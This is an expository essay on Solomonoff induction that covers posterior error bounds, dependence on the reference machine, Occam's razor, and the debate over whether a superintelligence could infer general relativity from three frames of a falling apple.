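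They left noisy patterns as an open question. The dice game becomes such a case if the dealer reads out a number from an arbitrary source before each throw and uses it to choose the die. Hutter's solution is to replace the mixture's explanations for the whole sequence with rules that take the announced numbers as given and assign probabilities only to the throws. Dominance and the regret bounds then hold for every possible series of announcements, with K(μ) replaced by the length of the rule for the throws. The regret bound for a 100-bit rule is no larger than before, even if no program could produce the announcements.

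The disadvantage is that one has to decide in advance which symbols to predict, but the gain can be large even for exact rules. The slow convergence that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found can occur even if every label is 0. For suitably chosen inputs, the sum of M's errors on the first N labels can then grow at least in proportion to log N / (log log N)². With a mixture that takes the inputs as given, the sum stays below a constant.

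## One picture shown again and again: how past observations lower the bound

In all the bounds so far, K(μ) is the length of a complete description of the source, including the parts the predictor has already seen. Chernov and colleagues give an example in which this greatly overstates the error still to come. A source shows the same picture forever. The picture has 512 by 512 pixels, each with a random 24-bit colour. The whole picture counts as one symbol, so the predictor must predict all 262,144 pixels at once.

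Describing the picture takes 512 × 512 × 24 = 6,291,456 bits, and K(μ) is only slightly larger because the program also has to repeat the picture. The total bound allows M about 6.3 million mistakes, or a total squared error of 4.4 million, whereas a person would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Real photographs are less random, but Chernov and colleagues estimate that their complexity is often only 10 to 100 times lower, so the bound would still allow at least 63,000 mistakes.

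The limit is so high because its proof counts each mistake as one bit of log loss, and the first mistake here adds far more than that. M gives this picture a probability of about 2^(−6,291,456), so its log loss on the first showing is about 6.3 million bits. By dominance, all later showings together add at most a constant to that loss.

M becomes nearly certain after one repetition, because the second picture provides 6.3 million bits of evidence at once. With the repeated table of random bits, M needed about 50 symbols of the second pass, each of which provided one bit of evidence.

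### The bound given the past

To extend this argument to other sources, we need to measure how much of the source's description is still missing. The conditional complexity K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ when the machine also receives x as input. If x doesn't help describe μ, K(μ | x) is about as large as K(μ). Once x contains the picture, K(μ | x) is a small constant, because the program only has to copy its input for ever.

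It would be natural to guess that K(μ | x) ln 2 limits the error still to come after x. This is almost right. For any past x of l symbols, Chernov and colleagues prove that

expected future error ≤ (K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2 + a constant.

The left side adds up the squared errors from step l + 1 onwards, averaged over the ways μ might continue x. Researchers call this a posterior bound. For the picture, l is 1 and both terms are constants. The squared error at the first step is at most 2, so the total over the whole sequence is also at most a constant, instead of 4.4 million. We can also improve the total bound for other sources by allowing a squared error of 2 for each of the first l steps, adding the posterior bound for the rest, and choosing the l that gives the lowest sum.

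The proof applies dominance to a specially constructed predictor ψ. For the first l symbols, ψ gives the same probabilities as M. It then takes these symbols, x, as an extra input and mixes all explanations ν of what follows with weights 2^(−K(ν | x)). For every continuation y, this gives

ψ(xy) ≥ M(x) × 2^(−K(μ | x)) × μ(y | x), up to a constant factor.

A program can approximate ψ from below, and apart from some fixed instructions it only needs the number l. So ψ is itself one of the explanations in M's mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−K(l)). Dominance then gives, again up to a constant factor,

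M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(l)) × M(x) × 2^(−K(μ | x)) × μ(y | x).

Dividing by M(x) and taking logarithms shows that the log ratio of μ(y | x) to M(y | x) is at most K(μ | x) + K(l) bits plus a constant, however long y is. The remaining steps are the same as in the proof of Solomonoff's theorem.

M needs no special rule for using past observations as input, because its mixture already includes explanations that do so. Suppose the first 500 bits of a sequence are a program for the digits of π, and the digits follow. If no shorter program exists, K(μ) is about 500 bits. Once the program has appeared, the bound on M's remaining error falls to K(500) plus a constant, where K(500) is at most about 15 bits.

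### A misleading past

The length term K(l) can't be dropped in general. For a fair coin, K(μ | x) is a small constant for every x because the coin's program is so short. If the first l tosses all land on 0, M gives a 1 on the next toss a probability of about 2^(−K(l)), as it did before the late switch from zeros to ones, but the true probability is still one half. The relative entropy at the next toss is therefore about ½ K(l) bits, which has no upper limit as l grows. Chernov and colleagues prove a similar result for every computable source that gives each binary string a positive probability.

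This is compatible with the total bound because the coin produces l zeros with probability only 2^(−l), so such a past adds almost nothing to the average. A past that is very improbable under the true source can make M's forecasts worse, an effect Chernov and Hutter call disinformation in their talk slides for *Complexity Monotone in Conditions and Future Prediction Errors*.

The randomness deficiency of x measures how untypical the past is for the true source:

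d(x) = log₂( M(x) / μ(x) ).

For a fair coin, the deficiency of a string x is roughly its length minus its complexity. It is close to zero for an ordinary string of tosses and close to 1,000 for a string of 1,000 zeros. The chance that the first n symbols have a deficiency of k bits or more is at most 2^(−k), because M assigns each such string at least 2^k times its true probability, and M's probabilities for strings of the same length can't add up to more than 1.

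The deficiency also tracks M's future losses. If y follows x, M's log loss on y exceeds the informed predictor's by exactly d(x) − d(xy). After 1,000 zeros from a fair coin, it seems that M could lose an extra 1,000 bits. A mixture of only "fair coin" and "all zeros", with equal weights, does lose this much when the first 1 appears, because its weight on the coin has by then fallen to about 2^(−1000).

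M loses far less because its mixture also contains the explanation "1,000 zeros, then a fair coin", which has a short program. Chernov and Hutter credit Andrej Muchnik and Alexander Shen with a theorem showing that the deficiency can fall by at most K(μ) + K(d(x)) bits plus a constant, with d(x) rounded up to a whole number. If the coin's program takes 20 bits, the limit is at most about 37 bits plus the constant, since K(1,000) is at most about 17.

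The proof generalizes this idea. Strings with a deficiency above d have a total probability of at most 2^(−d) under μ, so we can multiply μ by 2^d on all their continuations without the total exceeding 1. The resulting explanation can be described with μ and d alone, so its weight in M is at least about 2^(−K(μ) − K(d)). This keeps M's probability for the continuation from being too low.

### A complexity that can only fall

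This theorem accounts for an untypical past, but its bound contains the full K(μ) again. Chernov and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved to K(μ | x) + K(d(x)), using the sequence of l zeros followed by ones as a counterexample. After the l zeros, the deficiency is close to zero, because M gives the zeros a fixed positive probability and the true source gives them probability 1. K(μ | x) is a constant, because a program that receives the l zeros can count them and switch to ones at that point. Yet M's log loss at the next step is about K(l) bits.

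The program has an unfair advantage here because it receives x as a finished string and can use its length, l. A predictor's record passes through every length as it grows, so its current length gives no information about the source. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare this to directing a driver to an exit on a long road. "The first exit after the first bridge" works however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is just as short, but a driver who hasn't yet seen the bridge can't follow it.

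Chernov and colleagues therefore define a new conditional complexity, written K_*(μ | x). The program must read the record from the beginning and decide for itself when to stop, without being shown where the record ends. A program that works for x then also works for every longer record that begins with x, so this complexity can only fall or stay the same as the record grows. With it, the finer bound holds:

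expected future error ≤ (K_*(μ | x) + K(d(x))) ln 2 + a constant.

Suppose a source prints n zeros and a 1, and repeats this block forever. After one block, the earlier bound is about K(n), because the past has n + 1 symbols. For the finer bound, K_*(μ | x) is a constant, because a program can find n by counting zeros until it reaches the 1. The true source gave the block probability 1 and M gave it about 2^(−K(n)), so the deficiency is about −K(n), which takes about K(K(n)) bits to describe. If n is a typical number with 1,000 binary digits, the bound falls from a little over 1,000 bits to at most about 17, plus constants. For n near a million, it falls from at most 29 bits to at most 9 or 10, but the constants could easily outweigh that difference.

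Even K(K(n)) overstates M's log loss after the first block. M assigns the endless repetition a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), as it does the first block, because the program for the repetition only has to store n. The probability therefore falls by at most a constant factor after the first block, so the log loss on the rest of the sequence is at most a constant.

The finer bound also avoids a problem with the earlier one, where more data can weaken the guarantee because K(l) tends to grow with the record. For any i up to l, K_*(μ | x) is at most K(μ | first i symbols) + K(i) plus a constant, so a useful passage early in the record still helps however much irrelevant material follows. On any sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ, the bound stays below a fixed limit as the record grows.

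Chernov and colleagues gave two definitions of the new complexity, one based on machines and one on lists of permitted inputs and outputs, and conjectured that they agree up to a constant. Andreev and colleagues disproved this, showing that the machine version can be larger by any number of bits. The bound is unaffected because its proof uses the smaller, list-based version.

### What a large record is worth

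How much M still has to learn thus depends on the part of the source's description that the past does not contain. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this to David Hume's point that induction seems to assume the future will resemble the past. The posterior bound holds without this assumption. If the future is unlike the past, K(μ | x) stays close to K(μ), so the past hardly lowers the bound.

The description of the encrypted stream consists of a 2,000-bit procedure and a 128-bit key. Suppose M has already been given a library of a trillion bits that includes the code for the procedure. A program for the stream then needs the key, about 40 bits to say where in the library the code begins, and some fixed instructions. The length of the library adds at most about 51 bits. The limit is therefore about 220 bits plus a constant, instead of 2,128. The library doesn't help with the key if someone chose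 the key at random afterwards.

The library may come from any source, even an uncomputable one, because the proof uses only the probabilities of what follows it. If the library is irrelevant, M can predict without it, and the limit rises by at most K(l) plus a constant, also about 51 bits here.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* describes two ways to supply such background knowledge. One is to put it at the start of the record, as with the library. The other is to give it to the universal machine as an extra input and weight each explanation by its conditional complexity. The second method avoids the length term, so the background knowledge can never raise the limit by more than a constant.

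Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in language models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and estimate how short that program can be if it has access to a model already trained on terabytes of data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. The shortest programs they found consist mainly of a compressed prompt.

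More relevant training shortened the programs further. After general training, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the model was trained further for use as an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. This training included practice problems from GSM8K, which may explain part of the effect.

These lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure the complexity of the task without a model, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The 4,358 bits are the length of the final program and exclude the training examples the researchers used to find it, so the figure is not the amount of data a learner would need. The results still fit the pattern of the posterior bound, in which little extra information is needed after a large, relevant record.

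Past observations can lower the bound by at most about K(μ), which is small when the source μ is simple. Achille and Soatto prove a similar limit on how much past data can reduce computing time. If the process that generates the data has a short description, any amount of past data can speed up the search for solutions by at most a constant factor.

The posterior bound relies on M's mixture being broad. For an arbitrary list of hypotheses, the future error is guaranteed only to be at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's weight after the past x. This bound can be very large after an untypical past, as in the mixture of "fair coin" and "all zeros". In 2007 Hutter knew of no bound for arbitrary lists that, like the one for M, depends on how much can be learned about the source from the past.

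Like the total bound, the posterior bound doesn't show when errors will occur, and its constants depend on the universal machine. A user also can't calculate it from the record, because two sources with the same record so far can have very different bounds. Suppose a source shows one random picture a million times and then switches permanently to another. Until the switch, its record is identical to that of a source that never switches. Just before the switch, K(μ | x) is about 6.3 million bits for the source that switches, because a program for the rest still has to contain the whole second picture. For the source that never switches, it is a small constant.

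## One world written in two programming languages: the constant in the bound

K(μ) is the length of a program in bits, so it depends on the programming language, which in this theory is a universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K(μ), and every bound that contains it, by at most the length of a translator between the two machines.

To prove it, call the machines A and B. Let t be the shortest string that makes B behave like A, so that B treats t followed by p exactly as A treats p. If p is the shortest program for μ on A, then t followed by p is a program for μ on B. A shorter one may exist, so

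K_B(μ) ≤ K_A(μ) + length of t.

Müller proves the theorem in this form in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. The same t works for every environment. A bound in the other direction requires a string that makes A behave like B, whose length can be very different.

Suppose the shortest program for some deterministic world takes 500 bits in language A, and language B needs a 10,000-bit translator to run A's programs. If B has no shorter way to describe this world, its shortest program for it takes 10,500 bits. The mixture based on A makes at most 500 mistakes, and the mixture based on B makes at most 10,500, a bound 21 times as large.

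No amount of computation changes this. A halting oracle would let us calculate each mixture's forecasts exactly, but they would still depend on weights fixed before the first symbol. Both languages can express the same programs, so we can learn which one suits this world better only from the observed symbols.

We can estimate the actual delay by assuming that describing a fair coin takes 20 bits in both languages and that no simpler explanation predicts the symbols better than chance. The mixture based on A then learns the sequence after about 480 symbols, and the one based on B after about 10,480. Until then, about half of each mixture's guesses are wrong.

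| Symbols seen | Wrong guesses with A | Wrong guesses with B |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 240 (50%) | 240 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| 1 million | 240 (0.02%) | 5,240 (0.5%) |
| 1 billion | 240 (0.00002%) | 5,240 (0.0005%) |

As the sequence grows, the error rate goes to zero in both languages. But with only 10,000 symbols, the choice of language determines whether the predictor has learned anything.

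Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, the complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines for which its complexities differ by any amount. The forecasts of two fixed mixtures converge with probability 1 if the source is computable, because both approach the true probabilities, but they do not converge on every sequence.

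Even this convergence is no longer guaranteed if we replace the mixtures with programs that a computer can run. Defenders of the theory answer the charge that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the charge that it depends on the machine by pointing to convergence. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that they can't use both answers, because different approximations don't always converge. Someone who uses M only as a benchmark can accept that it is uncomputable and keep the convergence, but convergence doesn't help when the record is short.

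### Short records and background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short record and any finite continuation, one can choose a machine whose mixture predicts that continuation. They propose putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, before the record so that the sequence is no longer short.

This remedy helps to the extent that the background knowledge already favoured the language that suits the new data. Random bits fed to B begin with the translator with probability 2^(−10,000), so B's mixture gives every string at least 2^(−10,000) times the probability that A's does. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of A's mixture by at most 10,000 bits, whatever the source. If D bits of this excess arise on the background knowledge, B's mixture can lose at most 10,000 − D bits more than A's on everything that follows. If D is 10,000, B's mixture does at least as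 well as A's from then on. If the two did equally well on the background knowledge, D is 0, and B's mixture may still lose up to 10,000 bits more than A's on the new data.

A short translator limits the total harm from an odd language, but not its effect on one particular forecast. Suppose machine C reads one bit and then runs machine A on the rest of its input. If the first bit is 1, C copies A's output unchanged. If it is 0, C copies the first trillion symbols and then prints only zeros. A library of a trillion symbols can't distinguish the two cases, so C's mixture then gives a probability of at least one half that the next symbol is 0, even if A's mixture is almost certain of a 1. The total harm is small because C can run every program of A with a one-bit prefix, and so loses at most one extra bit over the whole sequence.

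### Natural machines

Müller gives a simpler example of an odd machine. Suppose s is a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, random input produces s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller's "bad" machine prints s if its input is 0, and otherwise drops the initial 1 and runs the ordinary machine on the rest. This machine is still universal, but it gives s a probability of at least one half.

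Most people would call the ordinary machine the more natural one. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a machine is natural if it does not make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple. One possible test is whether an agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. The bad machine fails because its interpreter must contain s. Rathmanner and Hutter assume that natural machines always have short interpreters for one another, but admit that looking for the most natural machine to serve as the reference is circular.

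Leike and Hutter discuss the same test in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which constructs universal machines whose priors stop an agent from exploring. They also consider the reverse requirement, that the candidate machine have a short interpreter for the reference machine, which is the one that matters for the error bound. The bad machine passes with a one-bit interpreter and does almost no harm when used for prediction, while language B fails if A is the reference. Leike and Hutter object that both requirements only move the choice to the reference machine.

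Rathmanner and Hutter argued in 2011 that the exact choice of machine has little practical effect as long as the machine is intuitively natural. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a short interpreter. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* treats 100 as a reasonable size for a constant, and perhaps even 2^30. A 100-bit constant allows 100 extra mistakes, while a 2^30-bit constant allows about a billion.

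Using a specific, very small machine makes the constants definite. In John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, programs are bit strings that encode expressions of the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining functions. The bits 00 begin a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 refers to a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes a little over 200 bits.

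If two such languages can interpret each other in 300 bits, the limits on mistakes differ by at most 300. A difference of 300 is negligible for a source of a million bits, but not for one of 100 bits. A short self-interpreter doesn't prove that a language is neutral, because one can give a universal machine a one-bit instruction that means "run the rest of the input on this same machine". Müller uses such a machine in a proof. Short interpreters in several unrelated languages would be better evidence, though someone still has to choose those languages.

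### Averaging over all machines

A predictor can use several languages at once. If it averages the mixtures based on A and B with equal weights, its log loss on any sequence is at most one bit above that of the better mixture. With 1,000 equally weighted languages, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, so the choice among a short list of languages matters little. Covering all universal machines would require weights for infinitely many of them, and calculating these weights from program lengths would again require a reference machine.

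Müller tried to derive the weights from how easily the machines emulate one another. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it processes the rest of its input the way some machine, possibly a different one, would process a fresh input. Repeating this step, and following only paths that lead to universal machines, gives a random walk from machine to machine. The walk should rarely reach machines that others rarely emulate.

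Suppose only the ordinary machine and the bad one existed, and the walk moved from bad to ordinary with probability 1/2 and back with probability 2^(−1,000,000). In the long run, it would spend about 2^(−999,999) of its time at the bad machine. One could use these long-run shares of time to weight the machines without favouring any in advance.

For the set of all universal machines, no such shares exist. Müller proves this with a chain of machines V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Machine Vᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving it is therefore

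(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

The walk can drift away forever, so it doesn't settle into fixed shares. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

A second proof shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Any computable way of renaming the output strings, such as swapping all 0s and 1s, can be applied to every machine. The renamed machines emulate one another just as the originals do, so if weights depend only on emulation, a machine and its renamed version must get the same weight. Every string then has the same probability as infinitely many others. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, they must all be zero.

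Müller found smaller sets of machines that do have long-run shares, but renaming the outputs of such a set gives another set that could equally be called natural. Müller argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument applies to criteria that renaming leaves unchanged. For example, a description of a gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is mathematically better. We could choose between them using a criterion based on how scientists actually record such states, but this would add an assumption about which descriptions suit the world.

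### Two senses in which the mixture is optimal

Hutter proved two results that might seem to single out Solomonoff's mixture. The first is that the mixture is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

If such a rival existed, its expected losses, weighted by environment and added up, would come to less than the mixture predictor's, because all the weights are positive. But this weighted sum is the expected loss under the mixture's own probabilities, and the mixture predictor always chooses the action that minimises it, so no such rival exists. Hutter proves the same for squared error and relative entropy, but notes that it fails for some other measures, such as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

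Pareto optimality rules out very little, because every mixture with positive weights has it. A mixture that gives "all zeros" a weight of 1 − 2^(−10,000) and divides the remainder among all other explanations can make thousands of unnecessary mistakes on a simple sequence, yet no predictor beats it everywhere. The mixtures based on A and B are both Pareto optimal too. Hutter calls the property a minimal demand on any scheme that aims to be optimal.

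The proof also implies that a predictor can make one fewer expected mistake in a 10-bit environment only by making more elsewhere. If the additional mistakes all fall in 30-bit environments, there must be at least 2^20 of them, about a million. They could be spread out, with one in each of a million such environments. But this ratio comes from the weights, so anyone who would have chosen different weights has no reason to be persuaded by it.

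Hutter's second result is about the weights, and extends the earlier comparison for noiseless sequences to all environments. If a short program can approximate some other set of weights from below, the bound on total error under the weights 2^(−K) is at most a constant above the bound under those weights. The constant is roughly the length of that program.

The result compares guaranteed limits on error, not actual errors, and "short" again means short on the chosen machine. If A is the machine and B's weights are the alternative, the constant is about the length of A's translator for B, which gives the invariance theorem again. So the result doesn't help us choose a language.

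Hutter describes the reasoning as "more of a bootstrap argument", because considering only explanations that a program can approximate already relies on a preference for simplicity. The optimal weights aren't unique either. A program can approximate M from below, so M is one of the explanations in the sum. If we put all the weight on M, the forecasts are still exactly those of M.

### Occam's razor

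Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff induction as a formal version of it. Sterkenburg argues that the theory, including its bound on total error, does not justify the principle. M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities because of dominance, a property of any mixture that gives every explanation a positive weight. The forecasts would converge even if the weights rose with program length up to a million bits and only then began to fall.

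Sterkenburg adds that the link between M and short programs is not essential. Feeding the universal machine tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one yields the same class of mixtures, although a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. Every predictor's probabilities also correspond to code lengths in some code, so every predictor assigns higher probability to what is simple in its own code.

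Simplicity matters more when we ask how much data the predictor needs. At most 2^500 explanations can have a weight of 2^(−500) or more, so a predictor that considers infinitely many must give a weaker guarantee for nearly all of them. The weights 2^(−K) give the strong guarantees to worlds with short programs. This is a good choice if the actual world has a short program in the chosen language, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland showed in 2026 that a rival can beat universal induction only if its code already contains information about the data. Their result also supports preferring short programs, but it too measures the length of that code on a chosen machine.

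Mingard and colleagues are more sympathetic to the link with Occam's razor in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). They studied small networks that compute functions of bits and found that random parameter settings produce functions with short compressed descriptions far more often than complex ones. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, which also includes all hypotheses and gives much more weight to simple ones.

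In a 2026 reply, Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help explain why such networks work, but denies that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to the explanation. The networks favour what one type of compression makes short, which suits only some data. Calling them approximations of M explains little, since any computable predictor approximates M for some choice of machine and computing limits. No computable predictor has the universal reliability that made M attractive as an ideal.

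In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg defends a different argument for simplicity, in which simplicity is a property of a class of hypotheses and not of individual ones. A learner that picks the best-fitting hypothesis from a simple class needs fewer examples to make it likely that its choice is close to the best in the class. This holds whether or not the truth is simple. But a simple class may contain no good hypothesis, and what people already know about a problem will usually lead them to choose a more complex class.

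## A falling apple and the physics of 1911: learning natural law from little data

The success of physics is the best-known reason to think that the actual world has a short description in ordinary mathematical language. If it does, a predictor with unlimited computation might need very little data to find that description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made a well-known claim like this in the 2008 short story "That Alien Message". He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory, completed in 1915, that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky added that Isaac Newton's older theory might still be the dominant hypothesis, and that one frame might be enough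 if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The story is set in a world where one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and within a month and a half the changes form a picture of about 4.2 million bits. Another picture follows every ten years. From the first picture, scientists conclude that it shows either objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second picture are already strong evidence against the automaton. The third picture requires a major change in the equations of motion, and the fourth adds little. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity outwits them. Yudkowsky uses the humans to represent an AI and the senders to represent us.

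Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in the data. The story's narrator accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit unrelated to some quantity gives no information about it. The dispute is over how much information three frames of a falling apple give about the theory of gravity.

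A hypothesis is in view if the predictor gives it more than a negligible share of the weight. It ranks first if no rival has more weight. Relying on it is justified only if there are observations that would probably have been different if a rival were true. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be in view. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply to a stronger reading of his claim, in which Newton's law would be near the top of the list after three frames and general relativity would already be fairly likely.

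### Millions of bits, but about what?

The case for Yudkowsky's claim starts with the sizes of the data and the law. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames have about 22 million. One participant in the online debate guessed that a program of less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, could encode general relativity or quantum field theory. The frames would then contain more than 2,700 times as many bits as the program.

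Solomonoff's theorem seems to support this. Suppose K(μ) is 10,000 bits for the world that produces the frames, including the camera. If M forecasts the 22 million bits one at a time, its total log loss is at most 10,000 bits more than the informed predictor's. Its forecasts must therefore be very close to the true probabilities for nearly all the bits.

But the theorem is about forecasts, and M can forecast correctly without giving the true law much weight. If two laws gave a record the same probability, the record is not evidence for one over the other, however long it is. titotal makes a similar point by noting that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera would reveal little more than a toy camera.

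General relativity has some weight in M's mixture before the first frame. After the frames, its weight relative to Newton's law is

2^(K(Newton) − K(relativity)) × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton).

Here P is the probability of the frames under the shortest program for a world with the given law. If the two laws predict the frames equally well, the second factor is 1, and only the difference in program length matters. If relativity takes 10 bits more than Newton's law, it has about a thousandth of the weight of Newton's law, which might count as being in view. If it takes 100 bits more, it has less than 10^-30 of that weight.

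It therefore matters which of the two theories is simpler, and the participants disagreed about this. titotal sees no reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains everything in the frames. Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's equation is very short in the mathematics of curved spaces, and that flat space seems to add no complexity only because people are used to it. They also pointed out that equations that are hard to solve can still be short. This is right for M, because M ignores running time and one short routine could solve either theory's equations by brute force.

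The defenders' argument is stronger if the explanation already includes light and a maximum speed for all signals. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so it needs extra rules to fit with such a limit. Einstein had this background, but a predictor with three frames would have to find it first. No one in the debate calculated the lengths of the two explanations, and the difference would again depend on the programming language.

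### Laws that fit the same fall

titotal accepts that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that its speed changes. After that, each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

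Three frames are not even enough to test whether the acceleration is constant. They give three heights for any point on the apple, and some combination of starting height, starting speed and constant acceleration will always match three heights exactly, so a test needs at least four frames.

Even a long video leaves many explanations of the fall. These are some of them, with observations that would count against each.

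| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| All objects accelerate downwards at one fixed rate | Slower falls at high altitude |
| The camera is in an accelerating spaceship | Objects on opposite sides of a planet falling towards its centre |
| Masses attract each other by Newton's law | The exact motion of Mercury |

Nothing in the frames shows that gravity changes with distance. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens in proportion to the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, which is about 6,400 kilometres away. One metre higher, it is weaker by only three parts in ten million. Over a fall of one metre, this changes the apple's position by less than a thousandth of a pixel.

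One reply was that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point covers spheres whose area grows with the square of the distance. This is a good reason to give the law a high weight among laws of attraction, but it does not show that masses attract each other.

Newton's law predicts that two apples falling side by side in the same video attract each other, but the pull is far too weak to see, so the video would seem to count against such an attraction. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, would accelerate towards each other at about 3 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared. In ten seconds each would move just over a billionth of a metre, and a light breeze has a much larger effect. (The essay gives an acceleration about ten times lower, which makes no difference to the argument.)

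Explaining the fall by attraction requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple. titotal argues that Occam's razor counts heavily against this. That is not quite right for M, which penalises long descriptions rather than large objects. If a short set of laws produces planets anyway, a planet below the camera may add few bits to the description. But the predictor would first need grounds for giving more weight to such laws than to a rule about one falling object.

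The bent blade of grass poses a similar problem. Its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, and the picture shows neither. A heavy, stiff blade can bend exactly as much as a light, soft one.

Some participants suggested that the predictor might instead learn the laws of electromagnetism from the colours and reflections on the apple, and get from those laws to relativity. But an ordinary camera records only three brightness values for each pixel, and the predictor doesn't know which wavelengths the camera's colour filters let through. titotal adds that even a full spectrum would be hard to interpret for a predictor that knows nothing about temperature.

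### Finding the camera in the world

Predicting a camera's pixels requires more than a complete set of physical laws. The explanation must also specify where the camera is in the world and how light becomes a string of bits. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (Will Be Subjective)* (2010), Hutter argues that every theory of everything needs such an addition, covering the observer's location and means of perception, and that we should prefer the theory with the shortest combined description of world and observer.

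Without the second part, one could explain anything by assuming a large enough world. A tiny program can print every finite string of bits, one after another, and its output contains everything that anyone has ever observed. But stating where a particular record occurs in this output takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the program is useless for prediction.

An address in our own universe is fairly short. The observable part has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so a position to the nearest millimetre takes about 298 bits. The rough estimate below uses that figure and the participant's guess for the laws.

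| Part of the explanation | Length |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics | up to 8,000 bits |
| Position, to the nearest millimetre | 298 bits |
| Time since the Big Bang, to the nearest millisecond | 69 bits |
| Camera's direction, three angles to one part in 1,000 | 30 bits |
| Lens, colour filters and order of the pixels | perhaps a few thousand bits |
| The apple, the grass and the lighting | unknown |

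The last item may be by far the largest. Which planets form and what grows on them depend on countless chance events. An explanation that starts from the laws must either specify these events, which makes the program longer, or assign the frames a lower probability.

One participant pointed out that under M, each bit needed to describe the link to the camera lowers an explanation's weight as much as each bit needed to describe the laws. The participant expected that after a few frames, most of the weight would go to explanations with more complicated laws but a simpler link. One such explanation is that the whole world is a flat picture in which a red patch speeds up as it moves down, which requires no camera or address.

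A physical explanation could still overtake it quickly. If the explanation is 10,000 bits longer, it has to save 10,000 bits by predicting the pixels better, which is less than 0.05 percent of the 22 million bits in the frames. Photographs are full of shadows, reflections and effects of perspective, which a three-dimensional world with light explains better. Three frames might therefore be enough to establish such a world, and this seems to be the best argument for Yudkowsky's general point. But explanations with Newton's gravity, general relativity or a fixed downward acceleration can all include the same geometry and light, so these savings do not help to choose among them.

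The frames may not come from a camera. titotal illustrated the essay with images of an apple and some grass, then revealed at the end that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A defender replied that someone had to write those programs, in a world whose laws allow for programmers. M also includes that explanation, but a direct description of the graphics program may be a shorter way to produce the same pixels.

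### How many frames would separate Einstein from Newton?

Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost the same fall for an apple. As an illustration, near the Earth's surface general relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of about GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is 7 × 10^(−10), or roughly one part in a billion.

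Suppose the picture is one metre high, so that each of its 480 rows of pixels covers about 2 millimetres, and the camera takes 30 frames per second. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres, or about ten pixels, by the third. Relativity changes this distance by 2.2 × 10^(−11) metres, about a hundred-millionth of a pixel.

Random noise does not hide such a shift completely, because it averages out over many frames. If the measured heights have normally distributed errors, each frame gives an average of

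(shift / typical error)² / (2 ln 2) bits

of evidence for the true theory. By comparing many pixels along the apple's edge, a predictor might locate it to within a tenth of a pixel, or 0.2 millimetres. The third frame then provides less than 10^(−14) bits.

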